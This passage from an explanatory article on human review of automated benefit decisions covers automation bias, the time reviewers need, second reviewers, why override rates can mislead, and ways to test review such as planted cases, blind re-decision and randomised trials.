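Another option is to show information without a recommendation, which Green considers promising but in need of more testing. The psychologist Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people came to rely more heavily on assistance that gave direct answers than on assistance that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. A tool that performs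 well at first may therefore leave staff less able to catch its later mistakes.

According to Green, studies have found that explaining an algorithm's predictions doesn't help people use them better and can make people trust wrong recommendations more. In one study, people's trust rose even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. However, Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations can reduce over-reliance if following them is easier than doing the task unaided and if people have a good reason to scrutinise the output.

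The red mark on Petrie's claim could meet the first of those conditions if it came with a reason the official can check with one telephone call, such as "Tax record lists a second employer." A chart showing that employment history contributed 31% of her score would not identify any fact for him to check.

A tool can also show how uncertain its output is, so that officials can spend more time on doubtful cases. The law firm DLA Piper says confidence scores may help if they are accurate and usable. This advice is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the scores work. A tool that did not process the physiotherapist's letter may still report high confidence in Petrie's care level. A warning that it had skipped an attachment would be more useful.

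Officials need time to use any of this. An official who reviews 40 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 11 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the official can do 22 a day, so the agency has to hire more staff, accept a backlog or decide which claims get less attention. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) lists reviewers' time, options and data among the things to ask about in any such arrangement.

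Training costs less than extra staff but can't replace time for review. Green cites research showing that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify the output. Spatola recommends training people in how they make decisions, not just in how to use the software. Having reviewers practice on files where the tool is wrong would be a sensible way to do this, though an agency should check whether the effect lasts.

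Officials also need protection when they disagree with the system. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of advice from the EU's data protection supervisor, says officials should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions. Petrie's official has to justify overrides but not agreements, and the agency could balance this by asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements. The experience of the Polish employment offices suggests that such burdens matter. But the bail judges' record shows that freedom to override isn't enough. Nobody should punish an official for a reasonable disagreement, but the agency should still check whether the overrides were right.

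Finally, a second person can review the case. The AI Act requires this only for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate.

Two reviewers are likely to catch more errors if they work separately. If each catches 30% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 51%, because the second catches 30% of the 70% that the first missed. If both read the same faulty summary, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the total could stay close to 30%. Each may also assume that the other has checked. A second reviewer who starts from the original file, without seeing the first decision, is likely to catch more of the errors the first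 missed, but this costs nearly as much as deciding the case again.

### Why override rates mislead

Officials can override some of a tool's results and still miss most of its errors, though agencies often treat overrides as a sign that review works. If a tool is wrong in 2,000 of 10,000 cases (20%) and officials override 1% of its results, they catch at most 100 errors, or 5%, even if every override is right. The share of errors caught can't exceed the override rate divided by the tool's error rate.

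A low override rate isn't always bad. If the tool were wrong in only 50 of the 10,000 cases, 100 overrides could correct every error. An agency can learn little from the rate unless it knows how often the tool is wrong.

A high rate doesn't prove that review works either. The table shows what might happen if the tool is wrong in 2,000 of 10,000 cases, assuming that overriding a wrong result always produces the right one.

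| Officials' behaviour | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right results made wrong | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override 1%, always rightly | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Override 25% at random | 2,500 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| Override 25% with some skill | 2,500 | 1,600 | 900 | 1,300 |

Officials who override at random leave the agency with 1,500 more errors than if they had accepted the tool's results, even though they override as often as officials who remove 700. This is a problem for regulators because Green notes that several guidance documents treat very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. An agency worried about this test could encourage staff to disagree more often, whether or not they had good reason.

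Recording overrides is still worthwhile because if officials keep correcting the same error, such as outdated employer information, the agency has found a fault to fix. But the records can't show how many errors officials missed.

### Three better tests

The most direct way to test whether officials catch errors is to plant cases with known answers. The agency takes old files whose correct outcome experts agree on, changes the identifying details, and mixes them into the normal workload with a wrong result from the tool. It also plants files where the tool is right, to see how often officials override good results. It withdraws all the planted files before anything reaches a member of the public.

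Suppose officials correct 60 of 200 planted errors, or 30%, and wrongly change 10 of 200 correct results, or 5%. Given the sample size, the true rate at which they catch errors is probably between 24% and 37%. If they treated the 10,000 real cases the same way, they would correct 600 errors and create 400, leaving 1,800 errors instead of 2,000. The review would help, but much less than someone might assume from the 10% override rate.

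The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Officials may easily catch an absurd payment but miss a summary that omits one sentence about getting dressed. They may also check the planted files more carefully if they learn to recognise them. Spatola advises testing people after repeated exposure, so an agency should repeat the exercise once staff have used the tool for several months. However, planted cases can't reveal a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

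An agency can make human review catch errors by having other experienced officials decide a random sample of finished cases again, including cases where the first official agreed with the tool. These officials work from the original files and don't see the tool's output, its summary or the first decision. When the two decisions differ, a panel settles the case without knowing who made which decision. The agency can then compare the tool's results with the settled answers to estimate the tool's error rate, which it needs to interpret its override figures. That estimate will be slightly low unless the panel also checks some files where everyone agreed, since everyone can make the same mistake.

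Officials disagree with each other even without a tool, so the agency needs a baseline rate of disagreement. If the second official disagrees with 15% of the original decisions, but two unaided officials would disagree on 10% of such files anyway, the tool can't explain the whole 15%. The second official can also consider only what is in the file. They would catch the omission of the letter from Petrie's physiotherapist if they opened the original photograph, but not if the agency had lost the photograph.

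Neither test shows whether the agency would be better off without the tool. To find out, the agency can randomly assign cases to officials who have the tool and officials who don't, as in the Colorado trial. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in results is probably due to the tool. The agency should judge the results by independent evidence, such as hospital records or the verdicts of a blind panel.

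Such a trial would need about 3,800 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 12% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, and someone would have to establish the right answer in every case. A large benefits agency handles that many claims in days, but a small council might need years or have to run the trial jointly with others. If a panel has settled the right answers, the agency can also work out how many errors the tool would have made alone in the group where officials used it. The agency would then know whether the officials improve on the tool, as well as whether the tool helps them.
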